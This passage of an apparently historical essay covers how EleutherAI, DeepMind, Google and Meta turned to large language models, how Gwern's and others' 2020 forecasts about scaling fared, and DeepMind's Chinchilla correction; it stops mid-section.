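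The volunteers who remained had trouble doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour week. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute, with donations and grants to pay staff. More than twenty of its regular contributors were soon working on research full time. Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner ran it. Its board included Leahy and Colin Raffel, who had led Google's work on T5. The Discord server stayed open to everyone.

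Books3 had made openness about data legally risky. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a US Senate forum in 2023 that every month she heard from organisations that wanted to be more open but were afraid to, because the law on copyright and training was so unclear. Publishing training data also makes it easier for authors to sue, and companies that still released their models had started to keep the data secret.

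The institute responded by assembling a collection without pirated books. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under licences that permit reuse, about nine times as much as the original Pile, and lists the licence of each source. To test the collection, the researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters, which performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of LLaMA at that size and with similar amounts of compute. A laboratory could therefore match the open models of 2023 without Books3, though this result doesn't show whether the same would hold for the largest models of 2026.

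In December 2026, EleutherAI described itself as an institute with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It says that people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times. It still wants researchers outside a handful of companies to be able to study large models, but it no longer tries to match the biggest ones. It publishes data and software, studies how models learn, and runs a programme for new researchers every summer. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards, a problem that EleutherAI's early releases helped to create. As part of its safety work, the institute is trying to develop safeguards that survive retraining.

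## Google, DeepMind and Meta turn to large language models, 2020 to 2023

EleutherAI was determined to build a model like GPT-3 but lacked the hardware. DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, had enough hardware, but Gwern had argued in July 2020 that it lacked the conviction to build one. By the end of that December, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It did not announce Gopher until a year later, so for most of 2021 outsiders judging DeepMind's intentions did not know about the model, which was the most important evidence.

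### Four models and their dates

| Model | Company | Parameters | Period of training | Date of the paper | Compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | November and December 2020 | December 2021 | 1.6 times |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | before September 2021 | January 2022 | 1.1 times |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | before April 2022 | April 2022 | 8 times |
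| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | after September 2021 | May 2022 | about the same |

The training compute figures in the last column are calculated at six operations per parameter per token, except for LaMDA's, which is calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Only PaLM used far more compute than GPT-3, and its increase was still nowhere near the hundredfold that Andy Jones had expected within months.

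Chinese organisations turned to large language models at about the same time. Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) reported that the newest models from Google and Alibaba had one to ten trillion parameters, though such models use only a small part of the network for each token.

### Gopher's missing year

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, running 4,096 of Google's TPU chips for 920 hours (about 38 days), according to an appendix to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). A commenter in the LessWrong thread *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* pointed out that the model was already a year old.

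On 26 October 2020, Gwern noted that GPT-3 still had no rival in size. DeepMind started its training run at most about four weeks later. Its researchers had spent several months of 2020 collecting text, so they probably began the project in the summer or early autumn, around the time Gwern was arguing that DeepMind would not do it.

GPT-3 is the most likely trigger for DeepMind's turn to large language models. Rae and colleagues write that scaling laws had predicted gains from larger models and that GPT-3 achieved these gains in practice. They also trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens with a 2,048-token context window, both the same as GPT-3.

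DeepMind could build Gopher without much faith in scaling, however, because the model needed only about three times the compute already spent on its Go program AlphaGo Zero. A laboratory of that size could afford such a run just to find out whether OpenAI was right. Rae and colleagues list "understanding how strong language models can contribute to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among the model's intended uses, and DeepMind kept Gopher for its own researchers.

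Gopher beat the best earlier language model on about 100 of the 124 tests that allowed a comparison. On multiple-choice exam questions about world religions, it got 84% right, compared with 55% for the previous best. In high-school mathematics it got 24%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. Rae and colleagues suspected that the training objective was the cause, because a text predictor gains more from learning facts than from learning to reason, but they also thought that reasoning might appear in larger models. A DeepMind researcher who held the weak scaling hypothesis could have taken these scores as support for it.

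Rae and colleagues gave safety as another motive, and called it central to their work. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI depend on language. In one, two models debate a question in front of a human judge, and testing this properly requires models that can argue. Geoffrey Irving had worked on that proposal at OpenAI before he moved to DeepMind, where he helped design Gopher and its training. The team also cites a proposal by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. Safety researchers at OpenAI and in the rationalist community therefore supplied one of DeepMind's stated reasons for wanting a large model. It is harder to say how much safety mattered, compared with GPT-3's results, when managers decided who would get 4,096 chips.

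### Google's believers

Gwern's judgement fits Google less well than DeepMind, because some of Google's most senior engineers had believed in scale for years. In 2007 Jeff Dean and four colleagues described a translation system whose language model had trained on two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as much text as GPT-3. The model was only a huge table of how often short sequences of words occur, but they had built it on the principle that more text helps. In 2020, weeks after GPT-3, Google engineers published GShard, a method for training translation networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. They wrote in the paper's abstract that scaling had been "critical" to the quality of many practical systems. Gwern knew about GShard but thought Google did that kind of work only when it expected to use the result in a product.

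Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the GShard paper and led the 2017 paper on mixtures of experts, pushed hardest for large language models at Google. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, he circulated an internal memo, "Meena Eats the World", predicting that Google's chatbot Meena could replace the company's search engine. Google did not release Meena. Shazeer (2025) used the heading "I Told You So" in his slides for a lecture.

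Meena's successor, LaMDA, was about fifty times larger. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) say they were inspired by GPT-3, whose few-shot learning they attribute to scale, and by the finding that larger versions of Meena conversed better. Their co-authors included Shazeer and Ray Kurzweil, whose book had given Shane Legg his forecast two decades earlier.

Thoppilan and colleagues tested how much size alone would improve LaMDA by training versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and having people rate the replies. Larger models held better conversations, but size did much less for safety or for "groundedness", the share of factual claims that a reliable source supports. To improve those, the researchers paid people to label thousands of replies and trained LaMDA on the labels. The finished system writes several candidate replies, discards those it scores as unsafe,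 and ranks the rest. It can also use a search engine, a calculator and a translator before it answers.

These results gave Google a reason for caution even if it believed in scaling. Bigger models were better at conversation but still stated falsehoods fluently, and Google had a reputation for accurate answers to protect. By the time the paper came out, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left to start a chatbot company, Character.AI.

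Google kept scaling its language models but was much slower to let people use the largest ones. It trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. In a review of its work in 2022, Google Research compared PaLM with the best earlier models on 58 varied tests, and PaLM did better on most of them. The same review describes a language model that Google was using every day, which had 500 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as PaLM. It suggested code to 10,000 of the company's programmers, who got 2.6% of their code from it.

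### Meta copies GPT-3 on purpose

Zhang and colleagues at Meta gave a different reason for building a large language model, similar to one of EleutherAI's. They wanted outside researchers to be able to study a model like GPT-3, so they set out to match it and copied most of its settings.

The job was still difficult for a company with plenty of money. Zhang and colleagues used 992 graphics cards, ten times as many as EleutherAI had for its largest model. At the speed they reported, the cards could have finished in about a month, but the run took two. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Sometimes the loss shot up instead of falling, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier copy of the model and continue with smaller adjustments. Besides money and chips, a rival evidently had to learn how to keep such a run going. The team published its logbook so that others could learn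 from it.

Nobody at Meta had to believe in the strong scaling hypothesis to do any of this. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, openly scoffed at the hypothesis. Gwern guessed in 2022 that Meta's researchers were scaling up reluctantly, because they could no longer get results worth publishing without it.

### Gwern's two verdicts

In a 2021 LessWrong comment, Gwern wrote that his essay had held up. He said some companies had imitated GPT-3 but none had built anything much bigger, because "no one at relevant corporations truly believes in scaling" or wanted to commit the money. He thought a far larger model would cost about a tenth as much as a failed drug for erectile dysfunction. DeepMind had finished Gopher at least five months before he wrote this, since the comment mentions Anthropic's first $124 million of funding, which the company announced at the end of May 2021.

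The factual part of Gwern's comment still holds, because Gopher, with 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3, wasn't "much bigger" when GPT-3 had been over a hundred times bigger than GPT-2. His explanation is weaker, because he inferred what people believed from what their employers had announced, and DeepMind had announced nothing. He had also written in 2020 that DeepMind would spend heavily on a method once somebody had shown that it worked, which fairly describes what it did with Gopher.

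After PaLM came out in April 2022, he revised his view in another comment, writing that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved "enormously" towards scaling since May 2020 and now had enthusiasts inside. He thought DeepMind had moved quickly, judging by when it seemed to have started Gopher, and Google perhaps more slowly despite Dean's enthusiasm. His 2021 comment looks reasonable if DeepMind's turn is dated by publication, to December 2021, but if it is dated by training, a year earlier, the comment was already out of date when he wrote it.

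Gwern now saw a different obstacle. Neither laboratory seemed able to turn its models into products, and researchers kept leaving for start-ups where they could do so. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective from the same spring, he predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

### What Hassabis thought he had got wrong

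Demis Hassabis has confirmed much of Gwern's account of DeepMind. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The infinity machine* (2026), draws on conversations with him after ChatGPT came out, and UX Magazine has reprinted part of a chapter about language models. In its original business plan, DeepMind called it a mistake to think "that language is intelligence expressed". Hassabis believed a machine would have to act in the world, or in a game-like simulation of it, to understand what words refer to. Someone who had read all of Wikipedia but never picked up a glass would not know what its weight feels like.

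He told Mallaby he had changed his mind because language turned out to carry more information about the physical world than he had thought, and because people who rate a chatbot's answers pass on some of their own experience. He said he had also overestimated the variety of human life. He would once have guessed that describing everything people might do would take something like 10⁵⁰ bits, but roughly 14 trillion words from the internet seemed to cover most of it. The comparison is loose, because a count of words doesn't measure how many ways people can behave, but it helps explain his surprise. He said he would have expected the models to read all those words and still be "pathetic".

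Hassabis was describing the effect of a result rather than an argument. In the February 2024 interview *Demis Hassabis*, Patel asked him what the strong scaling hypothesis gets right. He answered that how far scaling would go was an empirical question. Five years earlier, he said, he would have thought that abstract concepts might need another breakthrough, perhaps something more like the brain. His view had changed a lot, but he had not adopted the strong hypothesis. He still divided DeepMind's effort about equally between scaling and invention, and he expected general intelligence to need a planning system on top of a large model.

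Other explanations of DeepMind's slowness don't involve beliefs about scale. The essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* points out that DeepMind chose problems it could clearly solve, such as Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, whereas nobody could have said beforehand what score would make a text predictor like GPT-3 a success. The LessWrong post *Book review* also describes a difference in taste, quoting Mallaby that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence". The two explanations are compatible, since people who admire elegant solutions to well-defined problems are unlikely to volunteer for a huge training run with no clear measure of success.

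### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page on 30 November 2022. Its model was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Google's researchers learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted to use a chatbot despite its errors. They learned little about scale, since Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 and had trained a larger model since.

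Google's leaders reacted far more strongly than they had to GPT-3. About five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. *Book review* also quotes this remark. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis told Patel that the merger let the two groups pool their computers and engineers. He said that Gemini, the language model they built together that year, used about as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured to have used, or slightly more. He thinks that without the public's enthusiasm for chatbots, DeepMind would have produced more specialised systems like its protein and Go programs, and general assistants would have reached the public some years later.

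In notes he later added to his 2022 retrospective, Gwern called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and said his forecast about frightened companies was his most important mistake. He also wrote that the merger ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. Hassabis, however, told Patel that the work had continued and that its ideas were going into later versions of Gemini. Both agree that the language model took priority after the merger.

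The companies reorganised before they sharply increased spending. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capital investment of about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Meta's fell from $32 billion to $28 billion and then rose to $39 billion. These totals include data centres and equipment for every purpose, so they are only a rough guide to spending on AI. The companies appear to have mostly redirected existing resources in the first year, then added large new budgets in 2024. In August 2024, Google also brought Shazeer back through a licensing deal with Character.AI that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

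The same people ran DeepMind when GPT-3 and ChatGPT came out, which makes its responses to the two useful to compare. GPT-3's published results prompted DeepMind to start an experiment of similar size within about six months, alongside its other work, whereas the popularity of OpenAI's ChatGPT changed the whole organisation's purpose. Arguments about scaling had less visible effect than either. Hassabis, Rae and colleagues, and Thoppilan and colleagues all explain their interest in scale by what large models had done, and none of them credits Gwern's essay or the debate on LessWrong.

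Shazeer's memo is a fairer test of what argument can achieve than any forum post, because he was one of Google's most respected engineers, he wrote to the people who could act, and he had a working chatbot to show them. They still did not release it. But Google was able to use his side's work when it later changed its mind. Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, ran on a small version of LaMDA when it opened to the public in March 2023.

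## Readers who became builders, and claims about the forums' influence

Hassabis and his colleagues came to believe in scaling because of results, but at least one engineer whom Google later hired, Sholto Douglas, credits Gwern's essay. He told Patel in a 2024 interview that reading it left him "completely scaling-pilled".

Testimony like this shows that somebody read an argument and believed it. To find out whether the argument changed what a company built, one also has to ask whether the belief came before the decision and whether the person who decided names the argument as a reason. The writer and the decision-maker could both have got the idea from an older source, or the company might have made the same decision anyway, so those possibilities have to be checked too.

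Douglas had studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted, and become a consultant at McKinsey. He did his own research from ten at night until two in the morning, and for at least six to eight hours a day at weekends. Much of it was about robots until he read the essay. He then decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Google gave him free computing time through the programme that had lent TPUs to Connor Leahy. James Bradbury, an engineer at Google, saw the questions Douglas was posting online about how to train such models, and was surprised because he thought he knew everyone in the world who was asking them. Google hired Douglas, who later understood that his hiring had been an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic outsider with some of its best engineers. By 2024 he was advising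 Google's chip designers on what future models would need, and by March 2025 he was at Anthropic.

Douglas held his belief before he changed his work, and he names the essay and mentions no older source. He already thought AI was one of the best ways to influence the future and was reading papers every night, so he might well have turned to large models without the essay. But it seems to have led him to the project he was working on when Bradbury noticed him.

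It did not turn Google towards scale, since Google had announced PaLM some months before Douglas entered the field. Patel said Douglas had been in the field for about a year and a half, which means he started around the autumn of 2022.

### Andy Jones and a cheap board game

Andy Jones read the scaling arguments and made one himself in a July 2020 post about an AI overhang. He had dropped his other plans because of GPT-3. His next work, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), tested whether a researcher with little money could learn anything about problems too expensive to study directly.

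Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect two opposite sides wins. Hex works on a board of any size, so he could make the problem larger as well as the network. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training a network to play a game by having it play against itself. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and had them play one another.

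A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three, over the range in which training helped. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took nearly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. The curves Jones fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well. All the training took about 500 hours of computing time on gaming graphics cards.

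Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, suggested that Jones also measure the trade-off between training and search. AlphaZero searches through possible moves during a game, and Jones found that a program with ten times the training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the searching. AI companies later used the same kind of trade-off in language models by having them reason at length before they answer.

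In the paper's acknowledgements, Jones credited Survival and Flourishing with funding the work. This charitable fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-standing donor to work on AI risk. Jones also thanked Kaplan, who had just co-founded Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano, Danny Hernandez, EleutherAI's Ben Wang and others.

By November 2021, Jones worked there too and was recruiting on LessWrong. He argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that GPT-3 had made part of AI safety an experimental subject. Researchers had previously only been able to predict what might go wrong with advanced AI, but now they could look for early versions of those problems in a real model. This required custom software of up to millions of lines, which few people in the field could write. He urged anyone who could contribute substantially to a major machine-learning library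 to apply. One reader asked why anyone should expect this work to reduce the risk from AI if OpenAI had plausibly increased it.

Jones says he changed course because of GPT-3 itself. The forum and the people around it gave him readers, money and advice, and later helped him recruit. Anthropic's founders already believed in scale when they met him, but they also needed engineers to train large models. The forums' effect on hiring is easier to document than any effect on strategy.

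### Models that persuaded people

Results also persuaded Kaplan more than essays did. He had been a physics professor for about six years when he moved into AI. In a conversation that Anthropic filmed with its founders, Amodei recalled persuading him without ever making an explicit argument, by repeatedly showing him what AI models could do and pointing out that the same methods worked on many different problems.

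Nat Friedman, who ran the code-hosting company GitHub when GPT-3 came out, tells a similar story. "I saw it and it really blew my mind," he told Patel in *Nat Friedman*. He contacted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI without knowing what product he wanted. The first prototype was a chatbot for programmers, which gave an excellent answer about a quarter of the time and a useless one otherwise. After four or five months of experiments, his team settled on a tool that completes code as a programmer types, and GitHub released it as Copilot. Friedman's interest in open models led him to support EleutherAI, which brought him close to the people who had discussed Gwern's essay, but he traces Copilot to GPT-3.

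New Savanna quotes Samuel Albanie's tribute to Moravec. Albanie became convinced of the theory in early 2021 because of a larger rival system, and only later found the idea in Moravec's essay.

Gwern's account of the wider change of mind fits these stories. Two years after GPT-3, he recalled that most people had first called the paper disappointing. Within six months, he said, the model's samples had been impressing them for so long that researchers were claiming to have expected it. By his account, the public had access to samples that were more persuasive than his essay.

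Branwen has also given a reason to distrust accounts of this kind. He complained to Patel in 2024 of a "systematic falsification of the actual origins of ideas" in research papers, where researchers replace trial and error with a neater story about insight. If he is right, the absence of forum posts from a laboratory's citations is weak evidence that they had no influence. The objection applies less to interviews. Douglas named a pseudonymous essay without hesitation, and Friedman had no obvious reason to hide one.

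Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, provides only doubtful evidence of the essay's influence. He said in Patel's *AMA* (2025) that Gwern had "had a big influence on all this" for him, but they were discussing why people forget details and learn general lessons while language models remember exact wording. Bricken may have meant only Gwern's theory about that difference. He mentioned no essay when he described his career the year before. He said that he had been studying sparse activity in networks, where few units are active at once, and happened to meet an Anthropic researcher, Tristan Hume, at a conference.

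The essay also reached people who hand out money or advise those who do. upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, reproduces an April 2023 tweet in which Matt Clifford wrote that he had probably shared the essay "more than any other post". Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a London firm that invests in start-ups. He helped the British government prepare its AI Safety Summit later in 2023, and in his January 2025 plan for the government he recommended expanding its public computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. The essay may have influenced that recommendation. But by 2025, after ChatGPT, governments had plenty of other reasons to want more computing capacity, and the tweet shows only that Clifford had read the essay and often shared it.

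### How the argument travelled later

Gwern started r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for scaling research, in the autumn of 2020, and the current version of *The Scaling Hypothesis* refers readers there for newer work. The forum carries links to papers, with comments, so a regular reader sees evidence as it accumulates rather than reading a finished argument once. Gwern's 2022 retrospective first appeared on Reddit.

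Patel's podcast took the argument to a much larger audience. He started it as a student in 2020, and his early guests included economists from George Mason University. He turned to AI mainly after ChatGPT's release, when he interviewed Sutskever, Yudkowsky and Friedman within a few months. *Between Hype and History*, American Affairs' review of the book he made from the interviews, describes an industry in which most people live within a few miles of one another and share news through conversation, private chats, informal blogs and Patel's show.

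*The Scaling Era* (Patel, 2025) arranges excerpts from the interviews by subject, with more than 170 definitions and illustrations for newcomers. It also reprints essays by other writers, including part of one of Gwern's. American Affairs notes that neither Yann LeCun nor Gary Marcus appears, and calls the result "a community talking to itself". The main doubter in the book is François Chollet, who designed a test of reasoning that language models did poorly on. The participants disagree about much else, and their dates for human-level AI, where they gave them, ranged from 2025 to 2040.

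This closeness affects the weight their testimony deserves. Patel told Douglas and Bricken that much of what he says on the show comes from a group chat and from friends, including the two of them. Douglas said they had all read nearly every blog that treats AI in depth. If three friends praise the same writer, they may well be right about his influence on their circle, but they are not three independent witnesses.

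In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, the most widely read later statement of the argument, at about 165 pages. He measured progress in "effective compute", which treats a better algorithm as extra hardware. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the computation, effective compute has tripled. He expected it to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to 2027, roughly the increase he saw between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought general intelligence by then was strikingly plausible, and wrote that this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

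The measure makes the strong and weak scaling hypotheses harder to tell apart, because Aschenbrenner assumed that new algorithms would keep appearing and counted gains from them on the same scale as gains from chips.

He thanked Sutskever, Carl Shulman, Douglas, Bradbury and Patel for discussions, a group with ties to the early forums, OpenAI, Google and the podcast. He then started an investment fund, with Friedman among his backers, so his essay did lead to investment, but in shares of companies that were already scaling. DeepMind had trained Gopher in 2020 and Google had reorganised around chatbots by the spring of 2023, too early for his essay or Patel's show and book to have been a cause.

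### Four claims about influence

The strongest claim for Gwern's influence comes from Patel, who introduced him in *Gwern* (2024) as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". Patel knows many of those people, though hosts tend to praise their guests. Later in the interview he called Gwern one of the only people outside OpenAI who had seen in 2020 where AI was going, which implies that OpenAI had seen it independently. Gwern claimed less for himself. He agreed to the interview partly to get "my small part of the story on the record", and in it he credited Moravec and other predecessors and said the 2017 Baidu study should have been the most important paper of its year.

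In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was also teasing him, since Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about the dangers. The next month Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

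Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres addressed a wider group of movements in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of surpassing ordinary humanity, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that they drive the pursuit of general AI. They also object to that goal on engineering grounds, arguing that engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose but nobody can specify the tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

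In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how scaling became a doctrine at OpenAI. The company called the growth in compute that Amodei and Hernandez had measured "OpenAI's Law", and then treated it as a pace it had to keep up with. By her account, this belief shaped the company's need for money and its move away from being a pure charity, and OpenAI's success then led the rest of the industry to follow.

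| Claim | Did the belief come before the decision? | Do those who decided name it? | Is there an older shared source? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern influenced the builders (Patel) | for Douglas, yes; for the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, no | some staff do, but no head of a laboratory | Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and the Baidu paper | the laboratories' turn to scale, almost certainly |
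| Yudkowsky sped up AGI (Altman) | yes | yes, Altman himself | Kurzweil, for DeepMind's founders | DeepMind probably; OpenAI less certainly |
| A family of ideologies drives the pursuit (Gebru and Torres) | yes, often by decades | some founders and donors do | the older sources belong to the family | the first AGI companies, perhaps not; many later models, yes |
| Scaling became OpenAI's doctrine (Hao) | yes | yes, in emails and interviews | the long trend in the price of computing | probably, but more slowly |

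### The wish to build AGI

Altman's claim does best on the second test because he was one of the people who made the decision. Earlier documents partly support him. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote on his blog that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI, and Bostrom had drawn heavily on Yudkowsky. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing advanced AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

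The email suggests two motives, competing with Google and making AI safe, which are hard to separate. Most entrepreneurs who wanted to compete with Google would have started an ordinary company with a product. Altman and Musk founded a charity to build general AI safely and for everybody's benefit, which makes much more sense if they had absorbed the argument that such a machine could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. Yudkowsky had hoped this argument would make people cautious, but in this case it seems to have helped start a second laboratory.

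Yudkowsky helped DeepMind in a smaller and more practical way. Its founders met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel also funded, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. But co-founder Shane Legg had been working towards general AI since reading Kurzweil around 2001. Yudkowsky's circle gave him access to money that he might have found elsewhere, though few investors in 2010 were looking to fund a company that had no product and aimed to build general AI.

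The shared-source objection weakens most claims about LessWrong's influence, but it does little to weaken Gebru and Torres's theory. If Legg got the idea from Kurzweil instead of Yudkowsky, it still came from within their bundle of ideologies. Amodei, who read both writers around 2005, also fits the theory. The same breadth makes the theory difficult to test, because an interest in very advanced AI is part of several of the ideologies that are supposed to explain it. People within the bundle have also drawn opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wanted training stopped, and Leahy signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, while Altman and Amodei went on building. Gebru and Torres can answer that all four think general AI is possible and enormously important, and that this belief attracts people and money to the subject even when the speaker means to warn them off. OpenAI's founding supports this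 answer.

Their explanation works less well for companies that joined later, which acted out of fear of OpenAI and Google. When Kevin Scott urged Microsoft to catch up in 2019, he was worried about Google's language products. Meta copied GPT-3 while its chief AI scientist derided the scaling hypothesis.

### The choice of scaling

None of the contributions Altman credits to Yudkowsky involves large networks. Yudkowsky had expected insight to matter more than size, and someone who followed his technical direction to build general AI in 2015 would probably not have trained a giant text predictor. Sutskever and Amodei had gained their confidence in scale from image and speech recognition.

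Worries about AI risk did affect the method in one way, through OpenAI's safety researchers rather than through any essay on scaling. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that his team wanted a language model that people could correct and question, and that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak for that, so Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, leading up to the full GPT-2, while Alec Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text. Paul Christiano, who wrote for LessWrong's readers, had worked with Amodei since 2017 on training AI systems from human judgements, and those methods need a model that can understand what people tell it.

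This influence clearly passes two of the tests. The safety plan came before the larger model, and one of the people who decided to build the model gave the plan as a reason at around that time. Kurzweil and Moravec are not an obvious shared source, since neither proposed teaching a machine human values through conversation. The fourth test is harder to pass, because Radford's results with GPT-1 already gave OpenAI a good reason to try a larger version, and Amodei had believed in scale since his time at Baidu. Without the safety researchers, OpenAI would probably still have built something like GPT-2, perhaps later and with fewer people.

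Hao regards scaling as a choice that others might not have made, and Friedman's recollections give her some support. When people told him that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was small for a company of its size, he replied that many others could have afforded it "and did not". Against her view, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were already building larger language models for their own reasons. But they increased the size severalfold at a time, while OpenAI increased it more than a hundredfold in one step. The people who chose that step had their own measurements to justify it.

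## How the 2020 predictions fared, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI had made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 in one step. Andy Jones expected Google, Facebook and others to take a similar step within months, but it took about three years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, used about 160 times as much as GPT-3.

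| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger, with "timelines measured in months" | Jones, July 2020 | wrong about the timing, right that companies would pay |
| Few organisations would change their outlook because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race | Gwern, 2020 | mostly right until ChatGPT, then wrong |
| Larger models would keep gaining abilities | Gwern, 2020 | right |
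| WinoGrande, a test of common sense, would fall by 10 trillion parameters | Gwern, 2020 | right, with far fewer parameters |
| Nearly the best possible scores on GPT-3's tests would take at least 1,000 times its compute, or about $1 billion | Finnveden, December 2020 | probably too high |
| Larger models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not" | nostalgebraist, July 2021 | wrong about later AI systems, unsettled for size alone |

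Gwern's forecast of continued gains did best. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In one question, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and "he" is Robert. GPT-3 got 77.7% right, GPT-4 got 87.5%, and people get about 94%. A fine-tuned Google network with 269 billion parameters had already reached about 96% in 2022. The forecast was fairly safe, since 10 trillion parameters left a lot of room. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had also warned that models often solve tests surprisingly early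 because the questions contain hidden statistical patterns.

Lukas Finnveden correctly predicted that progress would be steady, but he wrote that he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute were enough for near-perfect benchmark scores. GPT-4 used less compute than that and got 95.3% on HellaSwag, where a model chooses what happens next in a story and people score about 95.6%. It was still several points short on WinoGrande. Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which suggests that Finnveden's minimum estimate of $1 billion was too high, though Finnveden had expected better algorithms to lower the price.

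Nostalgebraist's forecast is harder to score. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, he also predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, so the forecast was wrong about the systems companies built. But he was writing about larger text predictors, and companies also gave their systems a great deal of further training.

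### The Chinchilla correction

Jones stated his forecast in terms of compute. This turned out to be wise, because parameter counts, which many people used in theirs, became a much poorer guide in March 2022.

That month Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised increasing model size much faster than the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter.

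DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher, and needed much less compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the old result mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Researchers normally lower it towards the end of a run, and the loss falls noticeably as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had planned the learning rate for runs of about 130 billion tokens, then used the losses partway through as if they came from finished shorter runs. Because the learning rate hadn't come down yet, those losses made short runs look worse than they were, and small budgets seemed to need more text than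 they did. Large budgets had no such error, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 but gave a different explanation for the gap between them. They traced it to three details, including that Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of their count, which matters most in small models. After correcting these details, they got nearly the same rule as Hoffmann and colleagues. Researchers agree that the old advice was wrong but still disagree about why.

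Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

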